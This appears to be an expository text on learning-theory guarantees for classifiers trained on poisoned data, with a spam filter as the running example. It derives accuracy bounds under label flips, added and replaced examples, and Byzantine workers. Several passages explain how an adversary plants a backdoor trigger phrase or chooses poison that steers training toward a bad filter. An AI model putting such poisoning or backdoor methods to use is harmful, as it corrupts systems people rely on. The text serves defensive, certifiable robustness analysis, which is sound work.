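A classifier that agrees with a wrong label is wrong about that example. If a fifth of the labels have been flipped, a perfect classifier scores about 80% on the training set, and one that scores 100% agrees with every flipped label. In general, if a share w of the labels is wrong and the classifier has training-set accuracy a, it agrees with wrong labels on at least a share a + w − 1 of the examples whenever that number is positive. With a fifth of the labels wrong, a classifier that scores 95% is therefore wrong on at least 15% of the training examples. Here w must be the actual share of wrong labels or a lower bound on it. An upper bound, such as a poisoning budget of 20%, is not enough, because the adversary may have used none of it.

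Whether these mistakes carry over to new examples depends on how the classifier fits the wrong labels. It may have learned a false rule, such as that lottery scams are legitimate, or it may have memorized individual exceptions that rarely affect other emails. Training-set accuracy is the same in both cases, so it is a reason to test the classifier on clean data but doesn't prove that its expected accuracy is low.

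When the adversary only adds examples, a classifier that scores 100% on the poisoned set is right about every honest example, however much poison the set contains, because the limit e/(1 − η) is 0 when e is 0. The score is harmless if the added examples are correctly labelled and the classifier has learned a correct rule from them. Even if the added labels are false, expected accuracy may not suffer. Suppose an adversary adds scams containing a nonsense phrase that never occurs in real mail, all labelled "legitimate". A filter can learn to let through anything with that phrase and still be right about all the mail that the company normally receives. The adversary then has a way past the filter, known as a backdoor.

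Under replacement, a perfect score on the training set guarantees an accuracy of only 1 − η on the original sample, even if every training label is correct. If lottery scams make up 5% of the original sample, for example, an adversary with a 5% budget could replace them all with ordinary, correctly labelled mail. A filter trained on the result may score 100% while labelling every lottery scam legitimate, which makes it wrong on 5% of the original sample.

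## From an uncorrupted sample to fresh data

Counting mistakes gives a range for a filter's accuracy on the uncorrupted sample, but the company needs to know how the filter will do on mail that has not arrived yet. The remaining step is to allow for the sampling gap. For one classifier chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality does this. If the n examples in the sample come independently from the source, then with probability at least 1 − δ the classifier's error on the sample is within

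√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of its expected error, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 9,500 honest emails and δ = 5%, this is 1.4 percentage points.

A trained classifier does not meet the condition, because the learner used the sample to choose it. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) compares this choice to picking an archer for a competition after each candidate has taken one trial shot. A poor archer rarely hits the bullseye, but among enough poor archers, one probably will and be picked. For the same reason, *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) does not treat the single-classifier inequality as a guarantee when the same sample is used for training and evaluation.

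An adversary can exploit this. Suppose the honest sample has 100 emails, and the candidates are one perfect filter and 1,000 worthless ones, each correct on half of all mail and independent of the others. Any one worthless filter has at least a 95% chance of scoring within 13.6 points of 50% on the sample, but the luckiest of the 1,000 will typically get about 66 emails right. Without poison, ERM still picks the perfect filter. But an adversary who has seen the sample can find the lucky filter, take an email it gets wrong, and add 35 copies with the wrong label. The perfect filter now disagrees with 35 labels and the lucky one with only 34, so ERM returns the lucky one. Its accuracy is 66% on the honest emails, but its expected accuracy is 50%.

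Holding out part of the data does not necessarily restore the single-classifier bound, even if the developer can tell which held-out emails are honest. If the adversary saw all the emails before the developer split them, the poison can favour a filter that happens to do well on the held-out ones too. Emails that arrive after training avoid this problem, since nobody could have used them to influence the choice of filter. With 2,000 such emails, all correctly labelled, the gap is 3.0 points and needs no allowance for poison.

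### A bound that covers every candidate

A developer who has only the training set needs a bound that holds for all candidates at once, which learning theory calls uniform convergence. Let H be the class of candidates and |H| their number. The derivation is short:

1. For one candidate, Hoeffding's inequality says that the error on the sample is ξ or more away from the expected error with probability at most 2·exp(−2nξ²).
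2. The probability that this happens to at least one candidate is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, |H| · 2·exp(−2nξ²). This step, the union bound, requires no assumption about how the candidates' mistakes are related.
3. Setting the sum equal to δ and solving for ξ gives

ξ = √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/(2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's error on the sample is within ξ of its expected error. Whether this holds depends only on the uncorrupted examples and the class. The adversary acts later and can influence only which candidate the learner returns, and the gap is at most ξ for every candidate. The bound therefore holds even if the adversary saw the sample and knew the algorithm, and even if the learner did not find the candidate with the fewest errors. In the example with 100 emails, ξ is 23 points, which is more than the lucky filter's gap of 16.

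The gap widens slowly as the number of candidate classifiers grows, because it depends on the logarithm of that number. With 9,500 uncorrupted emails and 95% confidence, the gap is 1.4 percentage points for one classifier, 3.0 for a million and 4.1 for a trillion.

The bound has to be derived using the uncorrupted sample because the poisoned examples are not independent draws from the source. When the label flips are random, the corrupted examples are still independent of one another, so Diochnos applies Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to them directly. He notes that this independence fails when an adversary can base its choices on earlier examples.

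The developer must also fix H before anyone sees the data, and H must contain every classifier that the training procedure could have returned on any training set, including poisoned ones. If the developer tries ten settings, each with its own million candidates, H has ten million members and the gap is 3.2 points. If a spam filter builds its vocabulary from the training emails, an adversary can add words to that vocabulary, so H must include the filters for every vocabulary that could have resulted.

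### The full bound for 10,000 emails

Take the filter with 97% training-set accuracy on 10,000 emails, and suppose that the training procedure chose it from a class of one million. If an adversary added 500 of the emails, the filter is right about at least 96.84% of the 9,500 honest ones. The sampling gap is

√((13.82 + 3.69)/19,000) = 3.04%,

so with 95% confidence its expected accuracy is at least 93.8%.

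If the adversary replaced 500 emails, the uncorrupted sample is the original 10,000. The filter is right about at least 92% of these and the gap is 2.96 points, so its expected accuracy is at least 89.0%. The gap can't be subtracted from the 96.84% lower limit for the surviving emails, because the adversary chose which emails survived and uniform convergence holds only for a random sample.

The same calculation for other values of η, with training-set accuracy still at 97%, gives these lower limits:

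| η | Honest emails, addition | Expected accuracy, addition | Original sample, replacement | Expected accuracy, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.97% | 94.0% | 96% | 93.0% |
| 5% | 96.84% | 93.8% | 92% | 89.0% |
| 10% | 96.67% | 93.5% | 87% | 84.0% |

Under addition, nearly all of the loss comes from sampling, and ten times as much poison lowers the guarantee by only half a point. Under replacement, each extra point of η lowers it by a full point. More data reduces only the sampling loss. With a million emails and η still at 5%, that loss falls to 0.3 points, and the guarantee becomes 96.5% under addition and 91.7% under replacement, where the poison still subtracts five points.

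Because the filter is rarely wrong, a developer can shrink the gap without more data. Hoeffding's inequality gives every candidate the same margin, wide enough for a classifier that errs half the time, whose score varies most from sample to sample. *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (2009) calls the result a "uniformly blurred view" of the class. Bennett's inequality instead uses the variance V of each candidate's loss, and for large samples its margin is close to 2√V times Hoeffding's. For a filter with an error of about 3%, this factor is about 0.35, which would bring the gap down from 3.0 points to a little over 1. The true variance is unknown, so the paper uses an estimate from the sample, which adds a small term to the margin. The developer cannot compute this estimate exactly without knowing which emails are honest, but can use the largest error rate that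 the counting limits allow.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, follow a similar route for neural networks. In the attack they study, the adversary adds a hidden pattern to a randomly selected share α of the training examples with one particular label and leaves the labels alone. Their proof picks out a part of the poisoned set that is still an independent sample from the source and applies a standard bound to it. With high probability,

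expected error ≤ (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) × training-set error + a sampling term.

The sampling term grows with the width and depth of the network and shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the size of the training set. With α = 5% and a training-set error of 3%, the main term is 12.3%. Simple counting under replacement gives a tighter bound here, at most 8% before the sampling term is added. Even with no poison, the factor in front of the training-set error is 4, so most of the looseness comes from the proof. When the training-set error is close to zero, however, their bound is better and goes to zero as the sample grows, whereas the counting bound always includes η. Their adversary does not choose which examples to alter, so the unaltered examples with that label still represent the altered ones.

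### Classes too large to count

The finite-class formula gives no useful bound for filters whose weights can be any real numbers, because |H| is then infinite. But many of these filters are nearly identical and tend to get the same emails right by chance. According to Seldin, the richness of the class matters, rather than the number of rules in it.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this richness. It is the largest number d of items for which the class contains a classifier for every possible assignment of two labels. Straight lines in a plane can separate three points in all eight ways, provided the points do not lie on one line, but no set of four points allows all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. For linear classifiers with p features and a constant term, d = p + 1. The version that Gorriz uses states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, expected error exceeds the error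 on the sample by at most

√((8/n) · [d · ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)])

for every classifier in the class. Here n is the size of the uncorrupted sample and e is 2.718, the base of natural logarithms, rather than the training-set error.

The proof compares the sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size, a step called symmetrisation. Only the labels that candidates give to these 2n items then matter, and by Sauer's lemma the class can label them in at most (2en/d)^d ways. A union bound over these labellings completes the proof, with the logarithm of (2en/d)^d replacing ln|H|. Like the finite-class bound, the result covers every candidate at once, so it also holds under steering.

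The formula's constants are poor. For a linear filter with 20 features and 9,500 honest emails, it bounds the gap at 38 points, and bringing this down to 3 would take about 2.5 million honest emails. Counting the possible filters gives a tighter bound even here. If the computer stores each of the filter's 21 numbers in 16 bits, there are at most 2^336 different filters, and the finite-class formula gives 11 points. *A Refinement of Vapnik–Chervonenkis' Theorem* (2026) improves the constants in some regimes by replacing Hoeffding's inequality with a normal approximation that has an explicit limit on its error.

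The VC dimension of a linear filter also grows with the number of features, so bounds based on it become loose when every word is a feature. Norm-based bounds avoid this by limiting the length of the weight vector instead. They rest on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random noise. Each example is given a random sign, +1 or −1, and the complexity is how strongly the best candidate's outputs correlate with those signs, on average over the random signs. The proof in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) starts with the largest gap that any candidate has on the sample, which is the most an adversary could exploit by steering. It shows that this gap is rarely far from its average, then bounds the average using the Rademacher complexity.

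*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives an upper bound of B/√n on the complexity of linear predictors with weights of length at most B and inputs of length at most 1, regardless of the number of features. *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (2020) proves lower bounds that match its upper bounds up to constants for several ways of measuring length, so a sharper estimate of the complexity would not help much.

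Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, apply a bound of this type to an adversary who sees the clean sample and can only add examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on the clean sample is within

ρR · (√(4/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)))

of the expected loss for every linear model in the class. Here ρ is the maximum length of the weight vector and R the maximum length of an honest input. The loss must depend only on the margin, which is the model's score for the correct label, and must not change faster than the margin does. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), qualifies. Steinhardt and his co-authors use the bound to rule out "overfitting attacks", in which poison would produce a model with a low loss on the clean training data but a high one on fresh data.

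With 9,500 honest emails at 95% confidence, the gap is 0.033 times ρR. Suppose ρR is 3 and the average hinge loss on the 10,000 training emails is 0.05. Under addition, the poisoned emails' losses can't be negative, so the average loss on the honest emails is at most 0.05/0.95 = 0.053. Adding a gap of 0.099 gives an expected loss of at most 0.152. Every mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the expected error is at most 15.2%. Under replacement, each of the 500 replaced emails could have had a loss as high as 1 + ρR = 4, which raises the limit on expected error to about 35%.

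A small norm is useful only if the model still classifies with a clear margin. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* explains that what matters is the ratio of the norm to the margin, because doubling all the weights doubles every margin without changing any prediction. Modern neural networks can be so flexible that none of these formulas gives a gap below 100 points.

### From expected accuracy back to the training set

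Sometimes the claim runs the other way. A supplier may state that a filter's expected accuracy is at least A, and a customer with access to the training set may want to check. Uniform convergence limits the gap in both directions, so the filter's accuracy on the honest emails is at least A minus the gap. In the worst case it disagrees with every poisoned label. Under addition,

training-set accuracy ≥ (1 − η)(A − gap).

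With A = 95%, η = 5% and a gap of 3.04 points, this is 87.4%. Under replacement, the limit is A − gap − η, or 87.0%.

Suppose the customer finds a training-set accuracy of 85%, and an adversary could only have added emails. At 95% confidence, this result shows that either the supplier's claim or one of the assumptions behind the calculation is false. If the assumptions hold, the claim is false, because the filter is right about at most 8,500 of the 9,500 honest emails, or 89.5%, and its expected accuracy is at most 92.5%. The supplier could reply that there was more poison than everyone thought, but the adversary would need to have added at least 7.5% of the training set to reconcile 85% with the claim. The supplier could also reply that the honest emails came from a different source than the mail the claim was about.

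Training-set accuracy above 87.4% does not confirm the supplier's claim of 95% expected accuracy. The filter with 97% training-set accuracy is well above that threshold, but its expected accuracy is only guaranteed to be at least 93.8%.

### Stability as an alternative

Uniform convergence bounds cover every classifier in the learner's class, including many that the learner would never return. Algorithmic stability gives a bound that depends on the learning algorithm instead. An algorithm is β-uniformly stable if replacing any one honest training example changes the expected loss of the resulting model by at most β on any example. A model that hardly changes when one example is replaced cannot do much better on that example than on one outside the training set. On average over honest samples, the loss on the honest examples therefore differs from the loss on fresh ones by at most β. *Unveiling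 the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives the standard proof, which swaps each honest example for an independent fresh one.

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, work out β for training that many computers, or workers, share. Each of k workers holds m examples and sends updates to a central server, and f of the workers have poisoned data. The server uses a robust rule that averages the k − f updates that agree best and discards the rest. For convex, smooth losses, they prove that

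β ≤ 2γG²T · (f/(k − f) + 1/((k − f)m)),

where γ is the step size, T the number of steps and G the steepest slope that the loss can have. The fraction f/(k − f) is the ratio of poisoned to honest workers. With 100 workers, five of them poisoned, and 100 examples each, the poison term is 500 times as large as the other one, and it does not shrink if every worker collects more data.

This bound depends on the poison because poison can magnify the effect of a single honest example. Suppose three workers send updates of 0, −1 and just under 1. The server averages the closest pair, 0 and nearly 1, and moves the model in one direction. If a change to one of the first worker's examples makes its update slightly negative, the closest pair now includes −1, and the model moves the opposite way. Boudou and colleagues use this construction to prove that the bound is tight up to a constant. Plain averaging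 avoids this instability but does not protect against poison.

The result assumes a weaker adversary than uniform convergence does. The poisoned workers know the sources of the honest data but commit to their own data before training starts, and the proof keeps the poison the same when one honest example changes. An adversary who has seen the sample could respond to a single changed example with entirely different poison. The same paper studies the harm such reactions can do by considering Byzantine workers, which can send the server any update and adapt it to what the others send. In one attack used in its proofs, the Byzantine workers switch to an enormous value after a tiny change in an honest update. When at least a third of the workers are Byzantine, the extra instability is on the order of √(f/(k − 2f)), which is larger than under data poisoning. For smaller shares, the theory does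 not determine the size of the difference, although in simulations with 15 workers the Byzantine attack did more harm at every number of bad workers from one to seven.

Stability bounds do not depend on the size of the class, so they can be useful where the class is too rich for uniform convergence. However, they cannot simply replace the 3.0 points in the email example. The basic result concerns an average over all possible samples, so a claim about one training set needs a high-probability version. The result also applies to a smooth loss rather than the share of mistakes.

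### Wording the claim

A bare statement that a filter is "at least 93.8% accurate despite 5% poisoning" leaves out most of what makes it true. If the adversary replaced emails instead of adding them, the correct figure is 89.0%, and if the class had a trillion members instead of a million, it is 92.8%. The 95% confidence also needs explaining. It refers to the draw of the honest emails, and it is not a 95% probability that this particular filter is good. A complete version of the claim would read:

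"With 95% confidence over the random draw of the honest training emails, this filter will correctly label at least 93.8% of new emails from the company's 2026 inbound mail. We assume that the honest training emails were independent, correctly labelled draws from that same mail. We also assume that an adversary added at most 500 of the 10,000 training emails, as our submission logs indicate, and altered or removed none of the honest ones. The adversary may have seen all the honest emails and known our training method. Finally, the guarantee requires that our training procedure could only have returned one of a million filters that we fixed before seeing any data, and that the filter agrees with 9,700 of the 10,000 given labels."

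## The best that any such bound can do

More data shrinks the sampling gap but not the allowance for poison. For deterministic classifiers, which always give the same input the same label, neither a sharper proof nor a better learner can reduce that allowance in general. This is because two different true distributions can produce the same training data after poisoning, and no classifier can be right under both.

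### Two truths behind one training set

Kearns and Li proved this for poisoning by addition in 1993. Their learner could request positive and negative examples separately, and Diochnos restates the proof for a learner with one source of examples.

The proof needs two inputs, u and v, and two candidate classifiers, c₁ and c₂. Both candidates label u "spam", but c₁ labels v "spam" and c₂ labels it "legitimate". One of the two candidates is the truth. In the uncorrupted source, v has probability η/(1 − η) and u makes up the rest. Whenever the adversary may insert an example, it inserts v with the wrong label. The learner then receives three kinds of example:

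- u with its correct label, with probability (1 − η) · (1 − η/(1 − η)) = 1 − 2η
- v with its correct label, with probability (1 − η) · η/(1 − η) = η
- v with the wrong label, with probability η.

The two labels of v are equally common. If c₁ is correct, the honest copies of v are labeled "spam" and the poisoned copies "legitimate". If c₂ is correct, the labels are reversed. The learner sees the same distribution in both cases, so more data would only make its estimates of the same three probabilities more precise.

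At η = 5%, v has a probability of 5.26% in the source, and a typical training set of 10,000 examples contains 9,000 copies of u and 500 copies of v with each label. Both candidates score 95% on this set, but their expected accuracies are 100% and 94.7%.

A learner that always returns c₁ fails whenever c₂ is the true classifier. A learner that picks one of the two at random still fails at least half the time when one of them is the true classifier. So no learner that returns a deterministic classifier can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η) with more than 50% confidence. ERM guarantees exactly this error under addition, before accounting for the sampling gap, so no other such learner can improve on its guarantee in general. A larger η does not help the learner, because the adversary can use the excess to add honest examples.

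The argument works for any class containing two classifiers that agree on one input and disagree on another, which covers almost every class anyone would use. Diochnos gives the example of two rules, one requiring the first n − 1 features on a list and the other requiring all n. They agree on an item that has every feature and disagree on an item that lacks only the last one.

The same result implies that a learner can reach an error below ε only if η is below ε/(1 + ε). As η approaches this ceiling, the learner needs many more examples. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, it needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples when η is Δ below the ceiling, where d is the VC dimension of the class. For a target error of 5.26%, the ceiling is 5%. Ignoring constant factors, the first term is about 53,000 at η = 4.9% and about 5.3 million at η = 4.99%.

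### The same argument for replacement

Bshouty and colleagues proved the matching result for replacement. The disputed input v now has probability 2η in the source. For each copy of v in the clean sample, the adversary independently changes the label with probability ½. It therefore corrupts each example with probability 2η · ½ = η, which is within its rate. The labels of v are then uniformly random whichever target function is correct, and a deterministic classifier that picks the wrong label for v has an error of 2η.

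At η = 5%, a typical training set of 10,000 is the same as under addition, with 9,000 copies of u and 500 of v with each label. Both candidates score 95% on it, but the wrong one now has an expected accuracy of 90% rather than 94.7%. The loss is larger because v was nearly twice as common in the original source as it was under addition, and this difference cannot be detected from the training set.

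This kind of ambiguity also affects the filter with 97% training-set accuracy. Suppose that 9,200 of its 10,000 training emails are uncontroversial and the other 800 are copies of one message, 500 labelled "legitimate" and 300 labelled "spam". The filter lets the message through and is right about everything else. With a budget of 500 emails, at least three histories fit:

| What the adversary did | Correct label | Filter's accuracy on the uncorrupted sample |
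|---|---|---|
| Added the 300 "spam" copies | Legitimate | 100% |
| Added the 500 "legitimate" copies | Spam | 96.84% |
| Relabelled 500 "spam" copies as "legitimate" | Spam | 92% |

The last two figures are the lower limits that counting gave for addition and replacement. Closer analysis of these 10,000 emails could not raise them, because the filter's accuracy would be that low if the corresponding history were true.

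The lower bounds assume that the learner has only the training examples and the list of candidates. Information from outside the training set can distinguish candidates that fit the examples equally well. For example, if the company's staff read the disputed message and recognise a scam, they know which label is wrong. The bounds also describe the worst-case source, and the adversary may do much less damage if no input or group of inputs sets the plausible candidates apart in this way.

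### Poisoning without a common input

Both arguments use an input that appears repeatedly, but real emails rarely repeat word for word. Diochnos's example shows that ERM is vulnerable even without repetition. It uses symmetric Boolean functions, which are classifiers that depend only on the number of ones in a string of bits. All strings of n bits are equally likely, and the adversary wants to push ERM's error to at least ε with a budget b slightly above ε/2.

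1. The adversary groups the strings by their number of ones. The group with j ones has probability C(n, j)/2ⁿ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j positions out of n. Even the most common group has a probability of only about 0.8/√n.
2. It selects groups one at a time until their total probability α reaches ε. The last group may overshoot the target slightly, but for long strings every group is small enough that α stays below 2b.
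3. In each selected group, it flips just over half of the labels in the sample. This uses about α/2 of the sample, plus at most one extra flip per group, which fits within b if the sample is large enough.
4. ERM takes the majority label in each group. That label is now wrong in every selected group, so the error on fresh strings is at least α.

For example, if the strings have 10,000 bits, the most common group has a probability of 0.8%, and the 13 groups with 4,994 to 5,006 ones have a total probability of 10.3%, just above a target error of 10%. With a budget of 5.5% and a little over 200,000 training strings, the adversary has at least a 95% chance of being able to carry out the attack. If it does, ERM gets at least 10.3% of fresh strings wrong.

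Each string has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the training set will almost certainly contain no repeats. The attack still works because every candidate in the class gives the same label to all strings with 5,000 ones, so for ERM they are equivalent to copies of a single input. The same was true of the lottery scams earlier, since each of the two filters gave them all the same label even though every one could have been worded differently.

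Unlike the two indistinguishability arguments, this example attacks only ERM. A learner that may return a classifier from outside the class can give different labels to strings with the same number of ones. If the labels in the selected groups look like coin flips, it could assign each string in those groups a fixed random label. It would then be wrong on about half of these strings whatever their true labels are, so its error would be about 5.2% instead of 10.3%.

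### Classifiers that flip coins

Blanc points out that in the argument for replacement, the adversary generates labels by flipping a coin, while the learner must choose a single label for the disputed input. A randomised classifier may instead label an input "spam" with some probability. Its error is the probability of a mistake on a fresh email, over both the draw of the email and the classifier's random choice. Flipping a fair coin on v halves the worst-case error in both of the examples with two truths.

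Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 1999 that no learner, randomised or not, can guarantee an error below ½ · η/(1 − η) under addition. They could approach this limit only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension, they reached 6/7 of the deterministic error. Blanc's error bound equals the limit plus an excess that shrinks as the sample grows. Like ERM's guarantee, his result assumes that the class contains a perfect classifier.

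The proof for addition writes "spam" as +1 and "legitimate" as −1. The classifier assigns each email x a score h(x) between −1 and +1, and then says "spam" with probability (1 + h(x))/2. For each candidate c, Blanc defines the loss

ℓ(c, h) = average over the training set of [c(x)y · (2 − h(x)y) − h(x)y],

where y is the given label. This expression has a simple reading. If c agrees with the label, the example contributes four times the probability that the classifier gets that label wrong. If c disagrees with the label, the example contributes exactly −2. The loss is therefore at most zero when

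expected mistakes on the examples that c agrees with ≤ ½ × number of examples that c disagrees with.

If this condition holds for every candidate, it holds for the true one, even though the learner doesn't know which one that is. The true candidate agrees with all the honest examples and disagrees with at most the ηN poisoned ones, so the classifier makes at most ηN/2 expected mistakes on the honest examples. Dividing by the number of honest examples, (1 − η)N, gives an error of at most ½ · η/(1 − η). The condition does not depend on η, so the learner doesn't need to know η.

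In the version of the lottery example where 46 poisoned emails are enough to fool ERM, the condition almost fixes the share of lottery scams that the randomised filter blocks. Filter B, the true one, disagrees with 46 labels, so the randomised filter may make at most 23 expected mistakes on the 45 honest scams and must block at least 48.9% of them. Filter A disagrees with 45 labels, so the randomised filter may make at most 22.5 expected mistakes on the 46 poisoned emails and may block at most 48.9% of them. Blocking 48.9% of lottery scams gives an expected accuracy of 97.4%, compared with 95% for the filter that ERM returns.

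Blanc proves that some classifier satisfies all the conditions at once, even with many candidates. The proof treats the problem as a game in which one player picks the classifier and an opponent picks the candidate with the highest loss. Since the loss is linear in h, von Neumann's minimax theorem applies, and the first player does as well by committing first as by waiting to see the probabilities with which the opponent will choose. So it is enough to find a good classifier for each possible set of probabilities.

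Given such probabilities, let t be the average label that the candidates assign to an email. The average loss on that email is 2ty − h(t + y), which is at most zero for both values of y if

2t/(1 + t) ≤ h ≤ 2t/(1 − t).

If the candidates are evenly split, t is 0 and the classifier must predict each label with probability 1/2. If three quarters of the weight is on "spam", t is 0.5 and h must be at least 2/3, so the classifier must predict "spam" with probability at least 5/6, which is higher than the candidates' three quarters.

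Blanc achieves this by drawing seven candidates at random and following their majority with probability 16/19, and otherwise following a single candidate. Near an even split, the permitted score rises twice as fast as t, and majorities of fewer than seven rise too slowly to match it. Using only seven candidates also limits the sampling gap. The class of seven-way majorities has a VC dimension within a constant factor of the original class's, so a classifier that does well on the honest examples also does well on fresh ones.

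To find the right probabilities, the algorithm starts with any candidate. It then repeatedly finds the candidate with the highest loss and gives it some weight in the mixture, until no candidate has a loss much above zero. Each search is an ERM problem with weighted examples, so the method is efficient if ERM is. The number of examples it needs is proportional to the VC dimension divided by the square of the excess error, but the constant in the theorem is unspecified, so we can't use the theorem to calculate a figure for a training set of 10,000 emails.

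### Replacement and label-only corruption

Under replacement, the earlier weighted average of surviving and removed examples gives the same algorithm an error of at most 3η/2:

(1 − η) · ½ · η/(1 − η) + η = 3η/2.

These are the best worst-case errors for each kind of learner, before any allowance for sampling:

| Corruption | Deterministic | Randomised | Deterministic, η = 5% | Randomised, η = 5% |
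|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | η/(1 − η) | ½ · η/(1 − η) | 5.26% | 2.63% |
| Replacement, unknown source | 2η | 3η/2 | 10% | 7.5% |
| Replacement, known source | 2η | η | 10% | 5% |
| Changed labels only | 2η | η | 10% | 5% |

A coin flip on the disputed input brings the error down to 5% in the example with two truths. The figure of 7.5% is higher because Blanc's lower bound uses a different attack, which combines a disputed input with a hidden one. Suppose that lottery scams and parcel notices each make up 5% of real mail, and a thousand other kinds share the remaining 90%. The adversary turns nearly all the parcel notices into wrongly labelled lottery scams. It keeps the few that remain as parcel notices but gives them the wrong label, so that parcel notices look as rare as each of the other kinds.

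The training set now contains lottery scams with evenly split labels, on which random guessing lowers the learner's accuracy by 2.5 points. It also contains about a thousand kinds of mail that appear rarely, each with consistent labels. One of these kinds, parcel notices, is actually common and has the wrong label, but the learner can't identify it from the data. If the class allows every combination of labels, the learner can do no better than follow the labels it is given, so it misclassifies parcel notices and loses another 5 points.

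This lower bound shows that randomisation cannot reduce the extra error of about η that comes from converting a learner for addition into one for replacement, which Blanc and colleagues had asked about.

A learner that knows how common each kind of input really is can detect such an attack, because lottery scams have doubled and parcel notices have nearly disappeared. Blanc turns this into an estimate of how much the adversary must have changed if a given candidate c were the truth. The estimate takes some group of inputs F and computes

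(share of training examples that c disagrees with or that lie in F) − (true probability of F).

On clean data labelled by c, the estimate is zero apart from sampling error, and each corrupted example can raise it by at most one example's share. So if c is the true candidate, the estimate is at most about η for every F. By a second minimax argument, some randomised classifier differs from each candidate by at most that candidate's highest estimate plus a small excess, so its error against the true candidate is at most about η.

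The learner can use a clean sample of unlabelled inputs instead of a full description of the source. For a spam filter, this could be a log of incoming mail that the adversary cannot alter. But the sample has to be larger than the labelled training set, and Blanc leaves open whether an efficient algorithm exists even when ERM is easy.

If the adversary can change only labels, the inputs in the training set are already a clean sample, and a randomised learner again reaches an error of η. Randomisation helps only with error against the true labels. For the disagreement rate, which agnostic guarantees usually bound, ERM already achieves about η.

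### Limits of the randomised results

Blanc proves that a randomised learner cannot, in general, achieve any of the improved errors if it is restricted to mixtures of the original candidates. In his example, each candidate labels exactly one input positive. Suppose that there are 20 inputs, that η = 5%, and that the training data contain every input equally often, always with a negative label. The true classifier may be a candidate whose one positive input never occurs in the real source, in which case the adversary added every copy of that input. Any mixture gives at least one candidate a weight of at most 1/20. If that candidate is the true classifier, the mixture has an error of at least 5%, whereas the optimal guarantee under addition is 2.63%. A classifier that labels every input negative would make no mistakes on the real source, but it is not in the class.

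No single learner is optimal for every kind of corruption, either. Suppose 150 of 1,000 training emails are lottery emails, 100 labelled "spam" and 50 labelled "legitimate". If an adversary added the 50, the filter must label such emails "spam" at least three quarters of the time to achieve the optimal guarantee for addition. If the adversary instead changed the labels of the 100, the filter must label them "spam" at most two thirds of the time to achieve the optimal guarantee for label changes. A developer has to choose between these guarantees before training. The learner for addition is still a reasonable default, because its error under replacement or label changes is at most 3η/2, compared with 2η for deterministic learners.

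Users may not accept a filter that flips a coin for each email, since the same message could get through one day and not the next. Blanc shows that the coin flips are unnecessary if no single input is common. The developer can instead fix one random choice for each possible input in advance, for example by computing it from the email's text, which makes the filter deterministic with nearly the same error. Only common inputs prevent this, and their labels are the easiest to check by hand.

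## Models that can memorise the poison

Counting mistakes on the training set works for a neural network as it does for any other classifier, but uniform convergence can't extend the result to new data. A uniform convergence bound must hold for the worst classifier in a class. If a class of networks can fit any labels, it includes a network that classifies all the clean training examples correctly and almost everything else incorrectly, and no bound for the whole class can rule that network out.

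For a class whose VC dimension equals the number of honest examples, the VC formula limits the gap between the two accuracies to 368 percentage points. This bound is uninformative because the gap can never exceed 100 points.

### Networks trained on random labels

Training might never produce such a network. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to lower the loss, and it may reach only a few of the classifiers the network could represent. A bound that covers only those few could still be useful.

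Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this possibility. They took CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained standard networks on the result without changing the training settings. These are their results without data augmentation or weight decay, two common precautions against overfitting:

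| Network | Labels | Training-set accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | True | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | True | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | Random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks trained on random labels classified new images no better than random guessing, which scores 10%. Yet their training-set accuracy was almost the same as with true labels, and training took only slightly longer.

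The two Inception rows show why we have no useful bound on the sampling gap. Both rows have the same network, number of examples and training method, so a bound that depends only on these three things must be the same for both. It must be at least 90 points, the gap with random labels, even though the gap with true labels was 14 points. Uniform stability has the same weakness because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it is a property of the algorithm that does not depend on the labels.

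The result also held on the larger ImageNet dataset, which has about a million images in 1,000 classes. A network reached 95.20% accuracy on random training labels without the usual precautions against overfitting, and about 90% with them. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples with d features, so memorisation doesn't require a huge network. For 10,000 emails with 1,000 features each, 21,000 parameters are enough.

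Another experiment randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards 90%. For a model like this, training-set accuracy does not show how much of the data is corrupt.

### What later work changed

Later research changed how researchers regard a perfect training score, which statisticians used to treat as a sign of overfitting, though it did not rescue the bounds. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews the evidence for benign interpolation, in which a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts well. In 2019, for example, Belkin and colleagues measured test error as they made models larger. The error first fell and then rose, as the textbooks predicted, until the models were just large enough to fit the training set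 perfectly. Beyond that size, it fell again.

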